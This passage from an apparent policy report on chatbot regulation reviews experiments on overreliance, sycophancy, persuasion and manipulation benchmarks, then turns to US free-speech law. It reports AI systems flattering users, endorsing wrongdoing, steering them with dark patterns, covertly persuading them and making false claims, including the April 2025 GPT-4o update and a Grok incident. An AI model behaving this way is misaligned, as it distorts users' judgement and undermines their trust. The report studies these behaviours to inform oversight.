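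This method has two limits. Answering before consulting the chatbot is itself a form of friction, so people who go straight to a chatbot probably rely on it more. The ratio also leaves out cases where a chatbot agrees with a user's own mistake.

### Hedged wording

An early experiment showed that a few words of doubt can help. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot search tool, four right and four wrong. For one group, some answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for another, with an impersonal version such as "It's unclear, but".

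The first-person wording reduced agreement with the AI from 81% to 75% and raised the share of correct final answers from 64% to 73%. The impersonal wording had smaller, statistically unclear effects. JCOTS's proposed default, which avoids personal pronouns, would rule out the wording with better evidence of a benefit. However, the experiment found no clear difference in accuracy between the two versions.

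Hedges were also associated with fewer correct answers when the AI was right. Within the group that saw first-person hedges, people answered 89% of questions correctly when the AI was right and hedged, compared with 92% when it was right and did not hedge. When the AI was wrong, they answered 52% correctly with a hedge and 44% without one. Hedges help most if they appear mainly on wrong answers, which requires a model that can identify where it is likely to be wrong.

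A fourth group had no AI and got 74% right, mostly by searching the internet. That comparison puts the AI at a disadvantage, because the researchers had arranged for it to be wrong half the time. But it shows that hedging only brought people's accuracy back to about what it would have been without the chatbot.

The wording a chatbot uses to express confidence strongly affects how often people rely on its answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured this rate for answers with different openings. It was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". A law that only required chatbots to express uncertainty would leave companies free to choose a phrase that still leads most people to rely on the answer.

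### Confidence scores

Confidence scores had little effect in the largest recent experiment, although they look more precise than hedges. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American users of generative AI a screenshot of one chat about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half of the versions were wrong. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 milligrams twice a day instead of 100.

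Some screenshots included a confidence label, a percentage or a sentence of confidence or doubt. The researchers set the confidence high or low regardless of whether the answer was right. People rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of five and low-confidence answers at 3.62. Since the signal changed ratings so little, even a score that matched the model's real accuracy might not help much.

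These were opinions about a screenshot, and nobody had to act on the answer. Still, interviews with eight users suggest why confidence scores may fail. Some users took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked, so she would not need to. Seeing "85% confident" could lead someone like her to rely too much on the chatbot.

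Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 users and found that asking the AI for a confidence rating was among the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the sources the chatbot provided.

### Explanations and links

Explanations and links have different effects, according to Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 Americans eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers, and advice from an invented chatbot that was wrong half the time. The first two columns of figures show the acceptance rates they measured, and the last column applies those rates to a chatbot that is right 90% of the time.

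| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | User's score, chatbot right 50% of the time | User's score, chatbot right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

When the chatbot gave only an answer, people accepted wrong ones more often than right ones. This happened because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so the chatbot's errors tended to match people's own hunches.

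Explanations made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. Links reduced acceptance of wrong answers by ten percentage points without reducing acceptance of right ones. Links alone give the best score when a chatbot is wrong half the time. If it is right 90% of the time, explanations improve the score more than links do, and the two together work best. The calculation assumes that people would treat a more accurate chatbot the same way, which they might not.

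When participants were given links, they opened one only 22% to 28% of the time. Some noticed that the source contradicted the chatbot, and 45 people reported changing their answer for that reason. But links also made people more confident when the chatbot was wrong, raising their average confidence from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale. The links in this experiment led to real, relevant pages, but if a chatbot invents its sources, links may only make a false answer look better supported.

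A few of the chatbot's explanations contradicted themselves, and people relied less on wrong answers when this happened. For example, the chatbot claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. As models become more consistent, users will lose this clue that an answer is wrong.

### Warnings

In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, one group saw a fixed line beginning "Remember to verify this information" under every answer. This measure was the easiest to implement, and it did surprisingly well. A second group saw red or pink highlighting on words for which the model had lower confidence. A third group saw the chatbot's reasoning but had to work out the final answer themselves. The table gives the results for the logic questions.

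| Version of the advice | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Highlighting of uncertain words | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Reasoning without the final answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

All three versions reduced overreliance, but only the reminder clearly improved people's ability to tell good advice from bad. Highlighting seems to have made people more suspicious of all the advice, although the drop in how often they followed good advice was not statistically clear. On a second task, guessing how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar, none of the versions clearly improved that ability. Each group had only about 100 people, who answered two questions per task. The researchers also warn that users may learn to ignore a fixed reminder.

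The wording of the reminder may have helped. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) found that users disliked vague statements such as "AI can make mistakes", which most already knew, and preferred instructions such as "double-check for accuracy". Users' preferences are weak evidence of what they will do, but a company has little reason to choose the vaguer wording.

A warning may work better if it appears only when something looks wrong. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) had 150 Americans plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation with a chatbot scripted to use dark patterns. For instance, it warmly recommended a hotel that was more expensive and worse rated than the alternative. In some groups, a separate program monitored the conversation and made a cartoon dog bark when it detected a dark pattern.

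Users who could dismiss the barking dog's warning accepted 54% of the chatbot's steered suggestions, compared with 72% in the group without the dog. In the group with the dog, 13% chose the worse hotel, compared with 50% in the other group. The experiment tested steering rather than factual errors. The dog also barked about four times per person at messages with no scripted dark pattern, so it may have put people off good advice too, but the experiment measured compliance only with the steered suggestions.

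### Making users think first

Some designs delay the answer or make users do some work before they can rely on it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), an experiment that shaped much of the later research, tested three such designs. Users had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or press a button to reveal it. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that identified it correctly 75% of the time.

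When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, 48% of people who faced one of these steps followed it, compared with 64% of those who saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Across all questions, however, the two groups identified the right ingredient 57% and 56% of the time. Based on these figures, the steps appear to have lowered accuracy by roughly five percentage points on the questions the AI got right. Participants also tended to like the system less when it protected them better from its mistakes.

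Newer evidence casts doubt on the button in particular. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked participants about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose a model that almost always answered these questions wrongly. Participants could always say that they did not know.

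In one of the experiments, people without AI declined to answer 32% of the time and got 28% right. People who could request AI advice declined only 2% of the time and got 11% right. Having to request the advice could do little to protect them, because they requested it for more than five of the six questions. In a later experiment, which showed the advice automatically, refusals fell from 35% to 1%.

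Financial stakes made people somewhat more careful. When Marcoccia and colleagues paid ten cents for a right answer and deducted ten cents for a wrong one, requests for advice fell from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six, and correct answers rose from 11% to 16%, still well below what people achieved alone. Access to AI also left people who would have admitted ignorance with false beliefs. In the experiment that measured confidence, it raised confidence from 30 to 76 when no money was at stake.

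Requiring more effort from users doesn't reliably protect them better. In the experiment with the barking dog, one group had to type a reply to each warning before continuing. People in that group accepted 63% of the steered suggestions, which was not clearly different from the rate with no warning or with a warning they could dismiss. In the jar task of Bo and colleagues, the share of people who moved at all towards good advice fell from 91% to 67% when they had to finish the chatbot's calculation themselves, probably because many did not think the sum was worth the effort.

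### When friction lowers the score

A measure can halve overreliance and still make people less accurate. In an invented example, a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, so a user who accepts every answer scores 80. The company then adds a step that leads the user to reject ten of the 20 wrong answers, but also 15 of the 80 right ones. The user answers those 25 questions themselves and gets half of them right, which lowers their average score to 77.5.

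The user keeps 65 right answers from the chatbot and correctly answers 12.5 of the 25 questions where they rejected its answer, for a total of 77.5. Overreliance has fallen from 100% to 50%, but underreliance has risen from zero to about 19%. The user gained five correct answers by rejecting wrong ones but lost 7.5 by rejecting right ones.

The next table uses the same rejection rates but varies the chatbot's accuracy. Accepting the chatbot's error can do more harm than making one's own mistake, so the last column gives the ratio of harm above which the added step is worthwhile.

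| Chatbot's right answers out of 100 | Score without the step | Score with the step | Ratio of harm needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 64.4 | 0.8 |
| 80 | 80 | 77.5 | 1.25 |
| 95 | 95 | 87.3 | 4.1 |

The step improves the score only if the chatbot is right less than about 73% of the time. Most of the experiments above used an AI that was wrong on at least a quarter of the questions, so they probably make friction look more useful than it would be with a current chatbot on everyday questions. A law requiring one specific kind of friction could help users at first but make their answers less accurate as models improved.

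Friction can be worthwhile even when it lowers the score, if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than the user's own mistake. Someone who doubts a chatbot's advice on a drug dose may wait or take less, which may do less harm than an overdose. Suppose an accepted error does five units of harm and the user's own mistake does one. With the chatbot that gets 80 right, friction then reduces harm from 100 units to 62.5. Friction therefore makes more sense for drug doses than for film trivia, but a rule limited to dangerous topics would require the company to sort conversations by content.

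What people do after rejecting an answer also matters. If they open a reliable source and get 90% of the rejected questions right, the score in the original example rises to 87.5 instead of falling to 77.5. The step raises the score whenever they get more than 60% of the rejected questions right. This is a good reason to prefer links to delays, since a link can help people both spot an error and find the right answer.

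### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act addresses overreliance directly, but only for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. Under Article 14, a provider must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically or too heavily on a machine's output. These people must also be able to disregard or override the output. The EU has postponed these duties along with other high-risk rules.

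Raising users' awareness is a weak goal for regulation. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 81% of users had noticed a chatbot giving them inaccurate information in the past month, yet only 14 people out of 1,000 always checked its answers. The dismissable warning tested by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, by contrast, changed what people chose without increasing their reported awareness of manipulation. An employer could teach every recruiter what automation bias is and still have recruiters who approve whatever the system recommends.

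Article 14 does not normally protect someone who asks an ordinary chatbot about a rash or a tax deadline. Article 50 does cover such chatbots, but it requires a notice that the user is dealing with AI, not that a particular answer may be wrong. The American chatbot laws described earlier mostly concern companionship, crises and children. Their bans on posing as a health professional remove one false reason for trusting an answer, but they do not limit overreliance or require sources.

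General consumer law might apply to some designs. If a company displays "95% confident" beside answers that are right only 70% of the time, a regulator could argue that the score is deceptive, much like any other false claim about a product. A company could avoid that risk by showing no score.

Overreliance depends on what users do, so an inspector could not measure it by examining the product alone. A regulator could instead require large chatbot companies to run trials before changing how answers appear. Each trial would include known errors and a group without the chatbot, and the company would report both rates and the users' final scores. A simpler design rule would require working links beside factual claims. An inspector could confirm in minutes that the links were there, but would have to read the answers and the sources to check whether the sources supported the claims.

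## Flattery and persuasion that come from training

A company can add a link below a chatbot's answer without changing the model. Flattery is harder to remove because it comes mainly from training, not from a button or setting, and users see it only in the text of the replies. Much of a chatbot's ability to change people's opinions also comes from training. A rule against either looks like a design rule if inspectors examine how the company trained the model, but like a content rule if they examine its replies.

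### How user approval produces flattery

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models in ChatGPT. The company starts with a model that can predict text and trains it to imitate a broad set of ideal replies. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, the company scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely.

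The score combines several signals, including whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. Flattery can enter through users' ratings. Someone who shows a chatbot a weak business plan may prefer praise to criticism, and a thumbs-up does not record why they liked the reply. In this invented example, two possible replies to that person each get a score for accuracy and a score for approval.

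| Reply | Accuracy | Approval | Total if approval counts for 30% | Total if approval counts for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest criticism | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Praise | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

Training encourages honest criticism when approval counts for 30% of the total, but praise when it counts for 50%. The change happens at about 43%. This can occur even if nobody at the company wants a flattering chatbot or writes an instruction to flatter, so an inspector who read only the system prompt would find nothing wrong. The effect can spread well beyond business plans because the training changes the model itself.

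### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. This early assessment was not based on a controlled test of each change.

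The update had passed OpenAI's review. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and launched the update because the users liked it. On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the sycophancy, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

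The trial with users was a poor safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new training signal, and a flattering model will do well in any test of whether people like it. A law that only required companies to try out new models on users would not have stopped this update. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to treat personality problems as a reason to block them. A legislature could make that promise binding, and an inspector could check the company's records to see whether it ran the tests and acted on the results.

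OpenAI says that its Sunday fix, a new system prompt, removed much of the harm before the company replaced the model. If so, a business that builds an app on another company's model can reduce flattery even though it did not train the model. This is relevant to who should be responsible for flattery.

### What flattery does to people's judgement

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models endorsed these actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every poster in this sample to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

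The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. The endorsing version did so about as often as leading commercial models. After eight exchanges, people who had talked to the endorsing version felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. When participants wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received flattering replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

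People also trusted the flattering version more and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again. A company that stopped its chatbot from flattering users might therefore lose some of them to a rival.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The differences therefore combine the effects of endorsement and criticism, and probably overstate what a company would achieve by making its chatbot neutral.

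Cheng and colleagues also tested two possible remedies in separate experiments. Neither using a machine-like tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI system changed the effect on their judgement. An impersonal default like the one ARI proposes could therefore make a chatbot less warm but just as likely to tell users that they are right. JCOTS's proposed default would limit sycophancy as well.

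### Three weeks with a flattering chatbot

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral version. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks on topics chosen because uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

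The sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group. The sycophantic group spent no less time with other people, but they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, which seems to explain part of the drop in satisfaction. They were also nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask friends and family.

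These effects are small, and the researchers had planned the satisfaction measure only as exploratory. They found no difference between the groups in general emotional wellbeing. An ordinary user could hardly notice a drop of 0.19 points, though it might matter if it persisted among hundreds of millions of people.

The researchers could not make the chatbot neutral just by leaving out any instruction to flatter, so they added a second step that removed approving language from each draft reply. Companies could do the same without retraining a model, though it would take some extra computing.

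OpenAI wrote after the April 2025 update that "a single default can't capture every preference", which is an argument for letting users choose their chatbot's style. To test how people would choose, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try the sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. These people tended to say it understood them best, not that its advice was the most useful.

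A menu of chatbot styles would therefore leave many users with a flattering chatbot. A neutral default that users could easily change might also fail, much as the overdraft rule did among the customers who most needed its protection. However, the participants had only three exchanges with each version, and friendlier chatbots lost their appeal during the month-long experiment by Kirk and colleagues, so some people might choose differently after a few weeks.

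### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Unlike a flattering chatbot, which makes people surer of what they already believe, a persuasive one changes their minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested what made models more convincing by having 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement out of 100 before and after the conversation.

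| Change to the chatbot | Average gain in persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| An instruction to supply facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Software that picks the reply most likely to change the user's mind (open models) | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

Software trained on more than 56,000 earlier conversations compared at least 12 possible replies at each turn and chose the one it predicted would shift the user's opinion most. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model on opinion from about six points to nine, which matched a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model.

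The most persuasive chatbots packed their replies with information. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a 0.3-point increase in persuasion. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

The same pattern appeared when AI competed with experts. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. AI still shifted opinions 4.6 points more than they did. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words.

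AI still outperformed the debaters after they returned with extra coaching. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' message length and writing speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under these limits, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

AI also raised more money than professional fundraisers. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had an unrelated conversation, those who talked to AI gave 21 pence more on average, and those who talked to the fundraisers gave seven pence more. In the opinion experiments, AI's effect had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

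### Covert persuasion in ordinary use

All these participants had agreed to a conversation in which the chatbot argued with them. A company that wanted to influence its users secretly would have to wait for the subject to come up. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot with the features of popular products and had 3,160 Americans use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally.

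The covert arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study moved a different group's opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. On whether the government should pay everyone $1,500 a month, these effects equal roughly 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

Part of the reason is that the chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. The arguments also had little effect on people who did encounter them. People whose earlier chats had suggested more openings later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as people with the fewest, but their opinions changed no more.

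Some participants seem to have noticed. On average, people with the covert version rated it as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company that pushed harder would probably persuade more people but would also be easier to catch.

The experiment may understate what a determined company could do, because the researchers used only a system prompt and did not train the model to persuade. However, they paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and added economic news to the app to create more openings. Their result is good evidence that a discreet instruction about one political issue achieves little, but weaker evidence about a model trained to persuade.

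Flattery remains just as worrying. Basic income rarely comes up, but a chatbot can flatter users in almost any conversation about their own plans, work or quarrels. Users raise these subjects themselves, and in the experiments they liked being flattered.

### Rules on training, personalisation and disclosure

These findings suggest that a rule on training would address a more powerful cause than a rule on personal data. A legislature could forbid companies to reward a model for changing users' political opinions. It could also require companies that train on user approval to test the new model for sycophancy. An inspector would enforce both rules by reading records of the reward signals and test results, so no official would have to judge a conversation.

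A rule on training would still miss a lot of persuasion. A model can become persuasive because its developer trained it to be informative, which most users want. A political campaign could also take a small open model and add software that picks among its replies, and a rule that applied only to large AI companies would not stop it.

Restricting personalisation would probably reduce persuasion very little. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, no method of tailoring arguments to the user added more than one point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found no evidence that tailored messages were much more persuasive than a single generic one. However, Hackenburg and colleagues tailored arguments using opinions and facts such as age and party, not what a user had confided over months. OpenAI also saw cases in which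 memory made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory generally does so. Privacy is therefore a better reason for memory rules than persuasion is.

The label experiments described earlier and those by Cheng and colleagues show that telling users they are talking to AI does not help much either. Giving information to auditors may be more useful. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot says, so outsiders can keep asking it the same questions and watch for a political shift. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok inserted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball. Anyone could spot that, but a subtler change might show up only when auditors compare thousands of replies from before and after it. A company could help by giving auditors a dated log of every change to its chatbot's system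 prompt.

Limiting the length and speed of replies would remove AI's main advantage over human persuaders. It would also make a general assistant much worse, because people often want a full explanation. But it might be reasonable for chatbots that campaigns or fundraisers use specifically to persuade people.

Accuracy needs its own rule. In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no link between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether people thought the persuader had made things up. A company could obey every rule about training, length and disclosure and still persuade people with false statements, which only a content rule would forbid.

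### Whether users notice

Regulators cannot rely on complaints to reveal manipulation, because users do not always recognise it. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people 11 scenarios, each with one manipulative and one neutral reply. Participants readily noticed commercial bias, intrusive questions and false claims of authority. They often took flattery and long-windedness for normal chatbot behaviour, especially when concentrating on a task. Some who did notice manipulation accepted it because they found it comforting, convenient or entertaining.

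Participants also disagreed about who was responsible. Some blamed the company, others the model or the user, and many thought several of them shared the blame. Someone who blames themselves for believing a chatbot is unlikely to complain to a regulator. The study was small, but it probably made manipulation easier to notice than it is in real life, where users don't see a neutral reply alongside the manipulative one.

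In the barking dog experiment described earlier, participants could flag suspicious messages as they chatted. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that 80% of participants flagged none of the manipulative messages. Flattery was the hardest to notice and the most effective. Participants flagged it 4% of the time and followed the chatbot's suggestion 77% of the time. They flagged human-like claims 14% of the time but still followed 73% of the accompanying suggestions.

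Teaching people about dark patterns beforehand did not clearly reduce how often they followed manipulative suggestions. The dismissible warning did, but it did not lead people to flag more messages. With only about 30 participants in each version, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the lesson.

A warning tool like this could help people who install it, particularly if it runs on their own device and keeps the conversation private. But most people will not look for protection against something they do not notice, so a regulator would have to test chatbots itself or make companies pay for independent tests.

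### Testing a tendency without judging single replies

An inspector can test a chatbot for flattery by telling it the same story from two sides, which mostly avoids the difficulty of deciding when praise is undeserved. Suppose two flatmates disagree about who should pay for a broken window. The inspector writes down the facts and sends them to the chatbot in two separate conversations, once as each flatmate. If the chatbot tells both of them that they are right, the inspector can see that it has contradicted itself without knowing who should pay.

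An inspector can measure a chatbot's sycophancy by presenting 500 disputes from each person's side and counting how often it sides with both people. The test works for disputes between spouses or business partners, which often have no settled answer. No single reply would break a rule based on this test, whereas one sentence may be enough to break New York's ban on flattery towards minors. The inspector should also count the disputes in which the chatbot condemns both people, since a company could otherwise pass by making its chatbot harsh.

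A regulator could measure persuasion without judging the replies, by randomly assigning people to different chatbots and recording their opinions before and after. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared seven models this way in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, and found that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. The comparison took 19,145 participants, so few regulators could afford to repeat it for every new model.

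Automated tests are cheaper. Kran and colleagues published one of the first, DarkBench, in 2025. It sends a model single prompts designed to bring out behaviour such as flattery, favouring the developer's brand or trying to keep the user talking. The researchers wrote example prompts by hand, used a language model to produce more, and had another language model grade the replies. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that DarkBench found dark patterns in about half of conversations across 14 models.

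A single prompt can't reveal behaviour that builds up over a conversation, so *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to play a user for up to six exchanges with the model under test. The suite combines 809 measures from 26 benchmarks, and each measure describes one helpful or harmful behaviour. A third model reads the conversation and decides whether the behaviour occurred.

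Results reported in October 2026 covered ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The models showed the helpful behaviours in 68.7% of the relevant conversations but avoided the harmful ones in only 53.1%.

| Area | Harmful behaviour avoided |
|---|---|
| Privacy and security | 72.8% |
| Social outcomes | 55.7% |
| Psychological outcomes | 44.6% |
| Learning and skills, such as doing a student's work for them | 16.3% |

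These figures come from conversations with simulated users who were told to provoke a failure and to change tactics if the chatbot resisted, so they do not mean that nearly half of ordinary conversations are harmful. Experts who reviewed a sample judged that 71% of the conversations put significant or extreme pressure on the model. The scores are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often real users come to harm.

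The grader, GPT-5.6 Luna, is another weakness. Experts reviewed a sample of its verdicts, and in 83.3% of cases a majority of them agreed with it. When it graded the same 240 conversations three times, it gave the same verdict each time for 82.5% of them. It was also one of the ten models under test, so it graded its own conversations. A regulator should use a grader from a company whose products are not in the comparison, or several graders from different companies.

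*CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of 15 manipulation strategies in 1,000 scenarios, also relies on a simulated user and an AI judge, and it acknowledges that the judge may miss subtle tactics. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) objects more basically that benchmarks cannot measure successful manipulation, because that requires a person whose view changes. A regulator does not need to wait for such a measurement, since a benchmark can show that a chatbot keeps using manipulative tactics, and experiments like those by Cheng and colleagues can show how such tactics affect people.

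### How much a sample can prove

Suppose an inspector runs 300 independent conversations and finds no violations. If the true violation rate were 1%, the chance of that result would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The inspector can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is three divided by the number of conversations, provided all of them are clean. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean conversations.

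Even a violation rate below 1% may be unacceptable. A chatbot that holds a million conversations a day could commit almost 10,000 violations daily and still pass the test with 300 conversations. That might be tolerable if the violations were flattery, but not if the chatbot were encouraging suicide.

A sample of 300 is also too small to settle close cases. If a law allowed a rate of 5% and the inspector found 12 violations in 300 conversations, or 4%, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 7%. The law would have to specify whether the company or the regulator bears the risk of that uncertainty.

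The conversations must also be independent. If the inspector uses 30 scripts ten times each, the ten conversations from one script will tend to be similar. If their correlation is 0.5, which is fairly strong, the 300 conversations contain about as much information as 55 independent ones, and finding no violations shows only that the rate is below roughly 5%. ImpactBench's 48,540 conversations include only six for each model on each measure. Six conversations without a violation, even if they were independent, would be consistent with a true rate as high as 39%.

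Grading errors can distort the result in both directions. A grader that misses one violation in five raises the limit from 1% to about 1.25%. A grader that wrongly flags 5% of clean conversations would report about 15 violations in 300 conversations, even if the chatbot had committed none. A person should therefore check every flagged conversation and a random sample of the rest.

### Long conversations and frequent updates

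Short tests can miss most of the risk for the heaviest users. If a chatbot misbehaves in one reply out of 1,000, it will do so at least once in 0.6% of conversations with six replies, but in 18% of those with 200. These figures assume a constant rate. If safeguards weaken as a conversation continues, as OpenAI has said they can, the figure for long conversations will be higher.

A test account also has no history, whereas a real user may have told the chatbot about months of problems. Velez and colleagues used a method that could help. They replayed participants' earlier conversations with the covert instructions switched on, to see how often the chatbot would have raised basic income. A regulator could similarly ask volunteers to donate long conversations, replay them with a new model, and examine how it replies when the user most wants approval.

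Updates can quickly make a test result obsolete. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, two versions of GPT-4o released less than eight months apart differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. A regulator would have learned little about either version from a certificate for "GPT-4o". An annual inspection would almost certainly have missed the sycophantic version of April 2025, which OpenAI began withdrawing three days after completing its release.

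A law could require companies to repeat the same tests before each update, including changes to the system prompt. The regulator should keep some of the questions secret, because a company could otherwise train its model to pass. The regulator could also test the public product every day with new conversations. If the share of disputes in which a chatbot sided with both people rose overnight from 10% to 20%, a sample of 300 disputes a day would reveal the change by the next day.

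## Free-speech limits on design rules and content rules

A regulator can act on a test for flattery only if courts uphold the law against flattery. In the United States, the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict or compel speech, and technology companies have used it to block many state laws on social media. Design rules appeal to legislators partly because a rule about a product's settings does not seem to restrict speech. Judges have accepted that argument for some settings and rejected it for others, sometimes within the same law.

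### Why content rules face stricter review

If a city limits the volume of loudspeakers in a park, lawyers call the rule content-neutral because it applies whatever the speaker is talking about. A ban on speeches about taxes is content-based, since it depends on what the speaker says.

Courts review content-based rules under strict scrutiny. The government must prove that the rule serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive rule would work. Content-neutral rules get intermediate scrutiny, which requires only that the rule serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. A rule that restricts no expression, such as a duty to encrypt passwords, needs no First Amendment review.

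Courts do uphold some content rules. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. A ban on sexual replies to minors is a level 4 rule, but it may be more likely to survive a legal challenge than many design rules if it covers only material that the law treats as obscene for children.

### Design laws that restrict speech

Some laws use the language of design to restrict speech indirectly. Daphne Keller, a specialist in platform law at Stanford, argues in her 2024 essay *Regulating platform risk and design* that "design", "systems" and "risk mitigation" are often euphemisms. Legislators cannot ban most speech that is lawful but offensive or dangerous, so they order platforms to reduce vaguely defined risks, and the platforms conclude that they should delete the speech.

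Keller asked a version of ChatGPT customised for regulatory questions what a platform would have to keep from children under the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal bill. It listed nine categories, including violent content, although the Supreme Court has held that California could not stop minors from seeing violence in video games. A chatbot's answer is weak evidence of what a law means, and ChatGPT also made mistakes about European law. Keller argues more convincingly that a company's own staff could easily read the bill the same way.

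Keller accepts that other design laws do regulate design, including privacy and security laws, competition laws that make rival services work together, and procedures for removing illegal posts that let users appeal mistakes. A law becomes a speech restriction when it compels or encourages companies to suppress lawful speech. By that standard, a rule that keeps training on chats off by default is a design rule, while most of New York's twelve "features" are restrictions on lawful speech.

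### California's two laws in court

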